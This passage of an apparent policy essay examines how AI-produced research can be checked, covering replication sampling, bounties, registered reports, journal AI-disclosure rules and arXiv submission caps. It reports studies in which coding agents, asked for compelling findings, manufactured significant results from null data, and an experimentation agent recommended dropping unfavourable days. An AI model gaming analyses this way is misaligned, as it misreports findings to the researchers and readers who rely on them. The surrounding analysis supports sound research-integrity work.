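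Merchant and colleagues made a different claim about GNoME, that its structures are stable, and outsiders can't settle that from the paper's own data. They noted that other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures. That is encouraging, but it covers only compounds that chemists happened to try and managed to make, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some contained radioactive elements too rare to be practical. Konstantin Jakob and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a model on known crystals and estimated that most compounds in databases of this kind would turn out disordered.

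At the A-Lab's pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 predicted crystals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind team, uses predicted crystals to illustrate a general problem. The paper argues that ideas now cost almost nothing to produce while testing them costs as much as before, so better systems for generating ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

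### Choosing what to repeat

A funder that can afford a few dozen repeats has to weigh how important a finding is, how doubtful it is and how much a repeat would cost. A crude score puts these together:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{chance the finding is wrong} \times \text{money that depends on it}}{\text{cost of the repeat}}$$

A respectable result with a 10% chance of being wrong, on which other groups are about to spend $20 million, scores 40 if a repeat costs $50,000 (10% of $20 million, divided by $50,000). A startling result that is 60% likely to be wrong, with $500,000 of follow-up work, scores 6 if a repeat costs the same. The respectable result should therefore usually be repeated first, even though the startling one makes a better story. If repeating it would take a $5 million trial, its score drops to 0.4, and the funder should look for a cheaper partial test. Money is a poor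 measure of harm to patients, which a funder would have to account for separately.

The chance that a finding is wrong is the hardest number to get. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a public competition, run by the Center for Open Science since 2025, that tests whether software can predict which claims will replicate. Such predictions are useful for deciding which findings to repeat first, but if the software shares a blind spot with the AI that produced the findings, it will rate the resulting errors as safe.

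A funder that repeats only the highest scorers also never learns how reliable the ordinary results are. For that it needs a random sample. Suppose an AI system has produced 1,000 results and 5% of them, 50 in all, are false. Someone picks 60 at random and tests them. Each pick has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance of finding no false result is roughly

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

The audit therefore has a nearly 96% chance of finding at least one false result. Testing 60 results at $50,000 each costs $3 million, compared with $50 million for testing them all.

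That sum assumes a perfect test. Suppose a repeat exposes a false result 80% of the time and wrongly fails a true one 10% of the time. The 60 picks contain about 3 false results and 57 true ones, so the repeats would flag about 2.4 false results and 5.7 true ones. Most of the failures would be false alarms. If another laboratory repeated the eight or so that failed, about 1.9 false results and 0.6 true ones would fail again, and the extra repeats would cost $400,000. Without this second round, the audit would seriously harm researchers whose work was sound.

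The audit also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. One confirmed failure in 60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 9%. The estimate is good enough to warn users but too imprecise for comparing two AI systems.

Someone other than the producer has to choose the sample of results to repeat, and only after the producer has fixed the full list. Otherwise the producer could take more care over the results it expects people to test.

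### Bounties and escrow

A bounty pays whoever shows that a published result is wrong. Software companies already pay people who report security holes. The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays reviewers to check influential scientific papers and pays them more for serious mistakes. Bounties work when the reviewer can point to the mistake, such as a wrong line of code or a miscopied number.

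Paying a bounty for failed replications works badly for experiments, because the easiest way to make one fail is to do it carelessly. If a technician overheats the cells and kills them all, no drug will appear to protect them, and the technician collects the bounty. Paying the same fee whatever the outcome removes that incentive. A bonus for a failure could still be reasonable if it is paid only after another laboratory gets the same result.

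With escrow, the producer of a result deposits money with a neutral party at publication to pay for testing, and gets back whatever is left if the result holds up. This is fairly cheap when combined with a sampling audit. A company posting 1,000 results would cover the $3 million audit by depositing $3,000 per result. But $3,000 is a lot for a doctoral student with one paper, so the deposit should probably be required only above some number of results a year.

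A deposit that the producer forfeits after a failed repeat needs more care. With the error rates above, a true result has a 10% chance of failing one repeat, so a $100,000 forfeit would cost an honest producer an average of $10,000 per true result tested. Requiring two failures in separate laboratories before the forfeit would cut that to $1,000.

Tomašev and colleagues think that AI agents may need smart contracts, programs that release payment automatically when a condition is met, to work together. Replication has no single clear condition for success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that the SCORE teams judged their results in thirteen ways, with success rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8%. Whoever picks the criterion in the contract therefore largely decides who gets paid, so I would trust such contracts for replications only if an outside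 panel sets the criterion before the work starts.

### Speed, ambiguity and software agents

Critics say replication is too slow to keep up with AI, and past projects support that view. The cancer project took eight years, and SCORE started in 2019 and reported in 2026. Some of that delay is avoidable, since the cancer team spent much of its time recovering details that a log would have recorded. Checks on existing data can be very quick. Institute for Replication's *Games & Events* lists 85 one-day meetings at which more than 3,000 researchers have rerun and reanalysed published studies. Clinical trials, however, can't be hurried. Amgen dealt with this by repeating the laboratory finding before starting a drug project, when discovering a wrong result costs least.

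A failed replication is also hard to interpret. Either team may have made a mistake, one result may be due to chance, or the effect may exist only in some places or groups. In 2016, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues criticized one replication in the psychology project because the original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

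Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this objection in *Many Labs 5* (2020). They took ten of the project's repeats whose designs had worried the original authors, had experts review improved versions, and ran the old and new versions in many laboratories. The improved versions produced about the same small effects, so poor copying explains some failures but not these. Fixing the criteria in advance, as NIH's May plan required, addresses another part of the problem by preventing anyone from choosing them after seeing the result.

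Readers also need to know when a finding has failed to replicate. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* offers a browser extension that shows replications and retractions next to a paper in search results. In September NIH (2026) launched Linked Discoveries, an experimental tool that places a finding among closely related publications. These tools cost little compared with the experiments, and without them people will go on citing results that have already failed.

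The newest objection is that software agents can do all this. They can probably do most of the work of rerunning code. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that agents rerun the analysis in every computational paper when an author submits it, look for coding errors, try reasonable variations and award a green, amber or red badge. The pilot would cost $10 million for 15,000 papers, or about $670 each, roughly a seventy-fifth of the cost of a replication.

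A green badge would mean less than it seems to, however. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 recent articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the articles' final datasets, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. Most of the problems arose in the cleaning and exclusions before the final analysis, so an agent that reruns only the last step would miss them, and even a perfect rerun would collect no new data.

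In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) go further and have an agent rebuild an experiment from the paper alone. They hid individual figures in 100 well-known papers, mostly on machine learning, and trained an agent called Faraday to recreate them. Faraday had one hour and part of one graphics chip for each figure, and ran a smaller version of the experiment when the original was too big. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences.

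The work is impressive, but the scoring makes Faraday a doubtful auditor. An AI judge gave marks for scientific integrity, but also for how closely the new figure matched the original and how well it supported the paper's claim. Training on these marks still rewards an agent for finding that papers are right. The judge was also GPT-5.5, the same model Faraday used to write its code, so the check was not very independent.

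Laboratory robots could extend this to physical experiments. King describes Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own yeast experiments in the 2000s. A modern version could repeat a simple assay overnight. The A-Lab was a similar machine, and its weak point was interpreting its results.

Before a funder relies on an auditing agent, someone should test it on a mix of papers known to hold up and papers known to fail, and count how many bad ones it catches and how many good ones it wrongly rejects. SCORE has produced a suitable set for testing reruns of code. Weech reports that its teams tried to reproduce 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. The agent would have to work without access to those outcomes, which are published and may be in its training data.

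## Reviewing a study's plan before its results exist

A registered report is an article that a journal accepts in principle, after peer review of its question and methods, before anyone knows the results. Referees can still improve a weak design at that point, whereas replication tests a claim after publication, when design mistakes are hard to fix. Editors also can't reject the study because its result is dull. The idea dates from 2012, and Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe it as blinding the evaluation of science to its outcomes.

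### From plan to paper

*Nature* began inviting registered reports in 2023. The first team to complete one, led by the social psychologist William Brady, studied whether social-media algorithms amplify emotive and toxic posts and whether this changes how users see their social world. According to an editorial in *Nature*, the team submitted its plan before gathering any data. Reviewers' comments led the team to study existing users of the platform Bluesky, who would care more about what they saw there than newly recruited volunteers would. The team then used three algorithms to change the feeds of 2,000 users for eight weeks. The work took a year and required hiring a software engineer, and Brady says it was feasible only because publication was certain.

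PCI Registered Reports, a free service that reviews such plans on behalf of authors and many journals, sets out the steps in detail:

1. The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis. Referees ask whether the study could answer the question, whether the sample is big enough, and whether the plan is detailed enough to rule out undisclosed choices later.
2. If the plan passes, the editor accepts it in principle, and the service deposits it unchanged in a public repository, the Open Science Framework (OSF). The authors can keep it private for up to four years.
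3. The authors run the study. If equipment fails or something else forces a change, they must ask the editor before they finish collecting data. A substantial change sends them back to step 1.
4. Referees check the finished paper against the plan. The hypotheses must be the same, and the authors must report every planned analysis. They can add others under a separate heading. The importance of the result does not count.

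If an author withdraws after step 2, the service publishes the plan and the reason for the withdrawal. The Journal of Consumer Research's *JCR Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) call the approved plan the "contract" for the paper.

Plain preregistration requires much less. Researchers post a time-stamped plan on a site such as OSF and start work. Nobody has to review the plan and no journal promises to publish the results, so a negative result can still go unpublished. To check whether the researchers kept to the plan, readers have to compare it with the paper.

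### What the evidence shows

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is the more surprising figure. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Even if every hypothesis in the 152 ordinary papers had been true, studies with that power would have confirmed about 122 of them, but about 146 came out positive. Many negative results must have gone unpublished or become positive during the analysis. The format may not explain the whole difference between the two groups of papers, though, since researchers may choose it for hypotheses they doubt, knowing that the journal will publish whatever they find.

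To test whether registered reports are also better papers, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 matched papers (*Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, 2021). Half of the matched papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals. On average, the reviewers rated registered reports higher on all 19 criteria, clearly for rigour but only slightly for novelty. The comparison was not randomized, so the difference may arise because careful teams prefer the format. The Center for Open Science, which co-led the study, also promotes registered reports.

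The evidence for plain preregistration is weaker. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, by Pick, Takola and colleagues, found only one study that examined it separately from registered reports, and that study found no sign that it reduced selective analysis. Plans are often vague, and researchers often depart from them without saying so. Pick and colleagues also cite work by Abel Brodeur and three co-authors, who found that preregistration prevented selective analysis only when researchers had written a specific analysis plan. This favours registered reports, because referees can demand the missing detail before the study starts.

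Few researchers use either method. Pick and colleagues estimate that 7% to 16% of psychology studies were preregistered in 2022, and under 1% of studies in ecology and evolutionary biology in 2023. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* counts 278 journals that offered registered reports in July 2023, a tiny share of the total. *Nature* had limited the format to the behavioural sciences and cognitive neuroscience, but opened it to all its subjects in June 2026 (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026).

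### A thousand cheap ideas

Suppose an AI agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are true. It runs one test on each, with 80% power and the usual 5% threshold. It confirms 16 of the true ideas, and also 5% of the 980 false ones, which is 49. The share of its discoveries that are real is

$$\frac{16}{16 + 49} \approx 25\%$$

The problem is that most of the agent's ideas were false, even though the agent did nothing wrong. A researcher who could run only ten tests would pick ideas with some reason behind them, and if half of those were true, about 94% of the discoveries would be real.

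The calculation also assumes that the agent runs only one test per idea. An agent that can drop awkward data points, switch outcomes or try another model will confirm far more false ideas. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant one between 54% and 98% of the time. The rate for a fixed question is probably lower, because the request encouraged such findings and the agents could choose the question as well as the method. The first row of the table uses 54% as a pessimistic case.

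| How the agent tests 1,000 ideas, 20 of them true | True ideas confirmed | False ideas confirmed | Share of discoveries that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches until an analysis works | 20 at most | 529 | under 4% |
| One test per idea, fixed in advance | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| The same, with the threshold divided by 1,000 | 2 | 0.05 | 98% |
| One fixed test per idea, then a second fixed test of the 65 successes on new data | 13 | 2.5 | 84% |

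Fixing one test per idea therefore helps a lot but still leaves most discoveries false. Dividing the threshold by the number of ideas removes nearly all the false ones but also most of the true ones. The researchers would need about three times as much data to get back to 80% power at that threshold.

The last row is usually the better choice. The agent explores freely, and the researchers then submit a registered report to retest its 65 successes on new data. They could also register the whole search. The journal would then publish the 935 failures too, and readers would see how many attempts the successes came from. Registering 1,000 ideas as 1,000 separate plans and writing up only the successes would hide that number.

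### Reading one plan

Referees who see only a finished paper can't tell how many analyses came before it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given different personas reached divergent and often opposite conclusions from the same data. Even so, 86% of the reports passed a methods review by a separate AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Each analysis was defensible on its own. The fault was in how the agent had chosen it, which the report didn't show.

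In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) ran a small experiment with American health survey data. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and another to find no link. Both succeeded using choices an epidemiologist could defend. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 extra units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006 (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no link). The second reported a p-value of 0.855.

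These results conflict less than they seem to. The first estimate is a fall of 0.0045 per unit, just inside the second agent's margin of error, which runs from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first estimate, and the effect would be tiny anyway. But a referee who saw only one of the papers would have had no reason to make that comparison.

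A referee who approves the analysis beforehand doesn't need to reconstruct which versions of it the researchers tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how many versions there can be. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse. A referee would need a full working week to look at every version for one minute, whereas a registered plan names the versions that count.

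Critics object that any single version is arbitrary, so Vaccaro proposes registering a set of versions and a rule for combining them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) examines a similar approach, in which agents run every defensible analysis and report how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis. Referees would then need to judge only whether the list of analyses is complete and reasonable.

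The saving has limits. Both stages of a registered report typically need several rounds of review, according to *Nature*, so each study takes more of a referee's time than a conventional paper does. AI agents can also write plans as quickly as they write papers, so a journal could end up with a backlog of unread plans instead of unread papers. PCI Registered Reports generally requires authors to have funding before they submit, which limits the number of plans for new experiments but hardly affects studies of existing data, which cost almost nothing to run.

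A large project can submit one plan to the service for several papers. A funder and the service can also review a plan together, so that one review decides both the grant and the acceptance. Cancer Research UK and the journal *Nicotine and Tobacco Research* have such a partnership.

### Plans written after the analysis

All of this depends on the plan being written before the data exist. Otherwise, an agent can try hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, pick one that works and write a convincing plan for it. The plan may show no sign of this, and its registration date proves only that it existed before the paper.

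PCI Registered Reports accepts studies of existing data and grades them by how much the authors could have known:

| Level | What the authors can show or certify |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove they have not had access |
| 4 | The authors certify that they have not had access |
| 3 | They have the data but certify that they have not looked at them |
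| 2 | They have seen some of the data but not the key variables |
| 1 | They have seen the key variables but have not run the planned analysis |

At levels 1 and 2 the service usually requires a further precaution, such as a stricter threshold or an analyst who doesn't know which group is which. Everything below level 5 has always relied on the authors' word. But the work that authors at level 1 say they haven't yet done used to take several weeks, and it may now take a single request to an AI.

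Agents also add a problem that certification can't solve. Many papers use the same public datasets, and a language model has probably read some of those papers in training. A researcher could truthfully certify that they had never opened a dataset, while the agent drafting the plan leans towards analyses that have already worked on it.

Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration has any point "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to require it, since expense no longer discourages researchers from trying many versions. That argument holds for honest researchers, who may not notice how many versions they have tried. Against dishonest ones, Vaccaro relies on a signed statement that data collection has not begun, a full account of pilot tests, and shared logs. These make lying riskier but do not prevent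 it.

### Ways to show that the plan came first

The most reliable remedy is to collect the data after acceptance, as Brady's team did, because an agent cannot search data that do not yet exist. This works less well when the subjects are AI models, as in the anchoring test, because a researcher can run the experiment privately, see the result and run it again after acceptance. Referees could reduce the problem by choosing some of the test questions or models once the plan is fixed.

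When new data would take too long to collect, an archive can hold back part of an existing dataset. It might release a random half for exploration and open the other half only after a journal has accepted a plan. A false idea that passed in the first half would then have only a 5% chance of passing in the second. Splitting the data reduces statistical power, so a test with 80% power on the full dataset has only about 51% on half of it. The archive must also open the second half only once per plan, or an agent can search that half too. The held-back data share any flaw in how the data were collected, which new data from another source might expose.

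Logging a study's plan takes less work than reviewing it but proves less. SourcePulse's *ape-papers* describes a project in which AI agents write policy papers from start to finish. Before each analysis, the agents record the research plan in Git, a system that tracks changes to files, and the timestamps show the order. But people can set the dates on their own Git entries, and the history wouldn't show a trial run on another computer. A record kept by the data archive or the AI provider would be harder to fake.

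Logs work better inside an organisation that controls the agents. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports on agents used in company experiments that compare two versions of a product. In some sessions the agent recommended leaving out days with unfavourable readings. One user had asked for "valid reasons we can justify removing this date". The team now audits completed sessions for requests like this, and for experiments that somebody extended after seeing the results. A journal can't do the same unless authors hand over every session, including the ones they abandoned.

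Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for studies that had no fixed plan. It uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. After the agent has chosen an analysis, the researchers reset it and run it many times on random portions of the data. They measure how often it chooses the same analysis overall, and how often it does so when that analysis happens to look favourable. The second rate divided by the first is the selection multiplier, $\lambda$, and

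$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda \times p_{\text{reported}}$$

If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value does not change. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, one OpenAI model was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. Multiplying a reported p-value of 0.03 by 2.42 gives 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

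In simulations, the method brought the false positive rate back to nearly 5%. But it assumes that the researcher wrote one prompt and did not change it. If the researcher read the first result and asked for something better, nobody can rerun that part of the search.

The funder Arnold Ventures already requires grantees whose studies use statistical inference to preregister them on OSF before the intervention or data analysis starts (*Pre-Analysis Plan Guidance*, 2025). Vaccaro wants funders to require preregistration for experiments with AI agents too, and conferences to encourage or require it.

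No journal or funder seems to have run a registered-report scheme specifically for AI-run studies, and the trials with agents have so far come from research projects. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes the closest equivalent, a test of AI agents called ReplicatorBench. Each agent must preregister a plan for replicating a study and then carry it out as written. This measures whether an agent can follow a required plan, which is easier than making sure that it had not already seen the answer.

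## Journal and preprint rules for AI-produced findings

Few researchers submit their plans for review, so journals first see most studies after they are finished. Many papers appear first on a preprint server, a site that posts papers before peer review. Journals and preprint servers now have AI rules on who may be an author, what authors must disclose, who is responsible for errors, and how many papers one person may submit. A paper can satisfy all of these rules even if nobody has checked the result.

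### Authorship and responsibility

Almost all editors agree that an AI system cannot be an author. The standard statement is *Authorship and AI tools* (2023) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. COPE reasons that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. Because it is not a legal entity, it also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations, and it excludes AI authors for the same reason.

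OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are an awkward case because the company listed itself as the only author. A company can declare interests and hold copyright, so COPE's legal argument against AI authorship does not exclude it. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* is stricter because it makes humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI.

Journals often copy COPE's text on author responsibility into their own policies. One Ukrainian journal did so in its *Generative AI Policy*, which makes authors "liable for any breach of publication ethics", including in the parts a tool produced. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, holds each author responsible for everything in a paper. That standard was already partly unrealistic for the 1983 charm paper, which had 99 authors.

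According to Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement*, COPE now tells journals to retract a paper if they cannot verify who wrote it, if accountability is uncertain, or if undisclosed AI use misrepresents the work.

### What authors must disclose

Publishers differ more on disclosure.

| | Where authors disclose | Polishing the prose | A proof that a model found |
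|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Cover letter and paper | Disclose | Disclose |
| COPE | Methods or a similar section | Disclose | Not clearly covered |
| Springer Nature, publisher of *Nature* | Methods, plus a declaration at the end | Disclose | Disclose |
| *Science*, under its November 2023 rules | Cover letter, acknowledgements and Methods, with the full prompt and the tool's version | Disclose | Disclose |

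COPE asks authors to disclose using AI to write the manuscript, make images, or collect and analyse data. A mathematician who gets a proof from a model and writes it up by hand has arguably done none of these. The gap matters because EDP Sciences, a French publisher of several mathematics journals, has adopted COPE's position.

Publishers have also changed their rules. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and replaced the ban with disclosure rules ten months later. Springer Nature became stricter. Its earlier rule, quoted in Usher Institute's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use* (2025), did not require authors to declare AI copy editing, but its later *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks them to. However, in *Nature Methods AI policy*, Manusights, a company that sells services to authors, interprets the current rules as only encouraging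 disclosure of light polishing, so authors could reasonably be confused.

### Whether authors comply

Few authors seem to disclose their use of AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu studied 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had an AI policy. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that only about 0.1% of 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. Yet 58% of researchers in a 2025 survey used AI tools in their work, according to *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum).

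The two figures measure different things, because some of that use was searching or polishing, which not every journal asked authors to disclose. But even if only one paper in twenty used AI in a way that its journal asked authors to disclose, that would be 3,750 papers, and 75 disclosures would cover 2% of them. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) also reports that AI-written text followed similar trends at journals with and without a policy.

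Lu and colleagues blame incentives when authors don't disclose AI use, since an author who discloses risks stigma and gains nothing. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that some authors may not disclose AI use even when asked.

Software that detects AI prose is not much help to editors. Lu and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's detector, which recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 submissions, this detector would flag 52 of them along with 72 that people had written. OpenAI withdrew it in 2023, and newer detectors do better. But even a perfect detector would not show whether anyone had checked the work, because authors can verify an AI-written paper line by line or describe an unchecked AI result in their own words.

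In May 2026 arXiv chose a better target, unchecked model output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote (FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. Such evidence includes citations to papers that do not exist and a note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

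Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Software can do much of the enforcement, and Aiken and colleagues report that three physics publishers have piloted automated citation checks. But the ban will still catch only careless authors, because anyone who runs the same software before submitting will pass, whether or not they have checked the argument.

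### Limits on how much people submit

arXiv has also restricted what people may submit and how often. Since October 2025 its computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review (*Attention Authors* (2025) is the announcement). Gault (2026) describes two later changes. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Since 1 October, each submitter has been limited to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at once.

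In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, which generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich says a small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, so good papers can wait days or weeks.

arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3% a month, so the cap had no visible effect on the total.

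The cap would probably have affected few authors in mathematics. Nee and colleagues counted 58,930 author names on mathematics papers posted between January and August 2026, and only 289 of them appeared on ten or more. The cap would have allowed each person sixteen. The number of papers rose by a third over the previous year, but more than half of that growth came from an increase in the number of authors, which a limit per person does not affect. The cap also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Computer science may have more authors who post unusually many papers, since submissions to arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years.

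The cap could still help moderators if it keeps out the worst papers. To show that it does, arXiv would have to publish the measures that Nee and colleagues suggest, such as moderator time per accepted paper, wrong rejections and appeal outcomes.

Avasthi (2026), who disclosed that Claude had organised her complaints into a blog post, objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the cap of two. Her first point is stronger because moderators do not judge whether results are correct. The cap therefore saves time on a light screening but does not help anyone verify the papers that get through.

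It also makes arXiv unusable for large releases. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts on the kind of repository the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence recommends. Nee and colleagues recommend exceptions for legitimate large collaborations and linked packages of results, which would make such releases easier.

In late 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, took a blunter approach and temporarily stopped accepting papers about AI. Because this kind of rule screens papers by topic, it excludes careful studies of chatbots and does nothing to stop poor AI-written papers on other subjects, such as housing.

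### A step the author can't explain

Suppose a mathematician, Ana, writes a paper with the help of an AI model. She has checked everything except Lemma 4, whose proof the model wrote. Her main theorem depends on that lemma, but after reading the two-page proof several times, she still can't see why the middle step works. She lists herself as the only author, discloses the model and her prompts, checks that every reference exists, and submits the paper as her only one that month.

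Ana has complied with the rules on authorship, disclosure and volume, and she accepts responsibility by signing. An editor might still object, because the ICMJE tells authors to "carefully review and edit" what AI generates, and *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) forbids them to delegate their responsibility to AI or to present AI-generated analyses as their own. Ana has arguably delegated responsibility for Lemma 4, but she disclosed its origin, and Springer Nature's ban on using a model for "core research reasoning" covers only undisclosed use. None of these rules requires her to say whether she understands the lemma, so the editor would probably never find out whether she does.

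Her signature identifies her as the person responsible if Lemma 4 is wrong, but it is not evidence that the lemma is right, because she would have signed the same form if she had understood it. The threat of blame makes authors more careful only if they expect someone to find their mistakes. If specialists closely read one such lemma in twenty, an author with a false one has at least a 95% chance of not being caught. Responsibility is therefore a weaker safeguard in fields with little capacity to check results, which need it most.

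Journals could also ask who checked each step that a result depends on, and how. Ana could answer that she had followed the proof, that Lean had accepted it, or that nobody had checked it. If editors rejected every paper with an unchecked step, authors in Ana's position would claim to understand steps they didn't. It would be better for editors to send Lemma 4 to a specialist. An editor who doubted an answer could ask Ana to explain the lemma in a ten-minute call.

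Verification is harder with experimental data. If an AI agent excluded 140 patients from an analysis and the authors can't say why, a referee would need the agent's logs.

Lu and colleagues usefully name these differences. A "full author" has verified all the content, while an "endorser" has reviewed the output and accepts responsibility for its quality. A "co-director" steers the AI at identifiable points, and an "idea-originator" supplies only the question. Ana is a full author of most of her paper and at best an endorser of Lemma 4.

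### Grading the finding separately from the person

These names are part of a larger proposal for two-layer certification. Lu and colleagues argue that publication has always certified both that a finding holds and that a qualified person contributed to it, and that AI has separated the two. They want referees to judge each one separately.

In the first layer, referees assess methods, evidence and statistics as usual, whether people or AI did the work. In the second, they grade the contribution by whether the best AI pipeline available at the time of submission could have produced it. An automated catalogue comparing gene activity in people and mice with inflammatory diseases would get an A. The grade would rise to B if a researcher recognised that some of the differences arise only because human and mouse blood contain different proportions of a certain white cell. Grade C is for ideas that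 overturn a field's assumptions, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Journals would also reserve slots for papers produced entirely by AI, chosen through competitions on agreed problems. These papers would show referees what AI can currently do, and referees could compare other submissions with them. An independent body would update the competition every few months.

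The slots are the most useful part of the proposal. They would give authors a place to publish work that they admit was done entirely by an AI system, which would remove one reason to hide the system's role.

The grades would help much less with checking. The first layer of review has to catch the errors, and Lu and colleagues leave it unchanged, even though human experts passed most of the conflicting AI reports in the *Agentic Garden* experiment. Lu and colleagues say that wrongly giving a machine-made paper a C does no harm to knowledge, because the finding is valid anyway. That is true only if the referees judged its validity correctly in the first layer, and the second layer gives them more questions to answer in the same time.

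Grade C may not last long either. In May, Lu and colleagues reserved it for work that requires thinking AI systems cannot yet reliably do. In October, an OpenAI model overturned one of a field's assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Referees might still credit the idea to the people who posed the question, but the referees would have to agree on where that idea ended. Lu and colleagues tried their scheme on only two invented submissions, so how often referees would agree is unknown.

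### Ledgers and checking budgets

Nee and colleagues aim more directly at verification. They suggest that researchers keep a task ledger, which is a short provenance record of what they delegated to AI. For each task, it lists the model and sources, the output the researchers kept, the independent check and the person responsible. A shortened version for Ana's paper might look like this:

| Task | What Ana kept | Independent check | Person responsible |
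|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the introduction | Two rewritten pages | Ana reread them | Ana |
| Search for earlier results | 31 references | Ana opened each one | Ana |
| Prove Lemma 4 | A two-page proof | None | Ana |

In an ordinary declaration, Ana could write that she "used an AI model to assist with writing and proofs", which would not tell a referee where to look. The ledger identifies Lemma 4 as the step to check. She could still lie about having checked it, but she would have to make a false statement about a particular step, which would make misconduct easier to establish than a vague declaration would.

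Nee and colleagues use the term "credibility debt" for unchecked work that authors pass on to readers. Readers spend hours on checks that would have taken the author minutes, and the debt grows when later papers rely on the unchecked work. The ledger returns some of that work to the author. It can stay short because a polished paragraph needs less detail than a theorem.

Servers could require ledgers from only some submitters. Nee and colleagues propose closer provenance checks for new or unusually productive submitters, with a person to hear appeals. Their mathematics data suggest that this is manageable. Between January and August 2026, 267 author names appeared on at least five papers after appearing on none in the same months of the previous two years. arXiv could ask only those authors for ledgers, leaving out the other 58,000 or so. Some will be talented doctoral students, so moderators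 should not treat a sudden rise in output as a sign of wrongdoing in itself.

They also want every project to budget for verification, including independent code review, replication, formalisation and expert reading, but they give no amounts. Suppose a group sets aside $50,000 for checking and writes ten papers, which allows $5,000 for each. If AI helps the group write forty papers on the same grant, each gets $1,250, enough for the automated rerun that IFP priced at about $670 but very little expert time.

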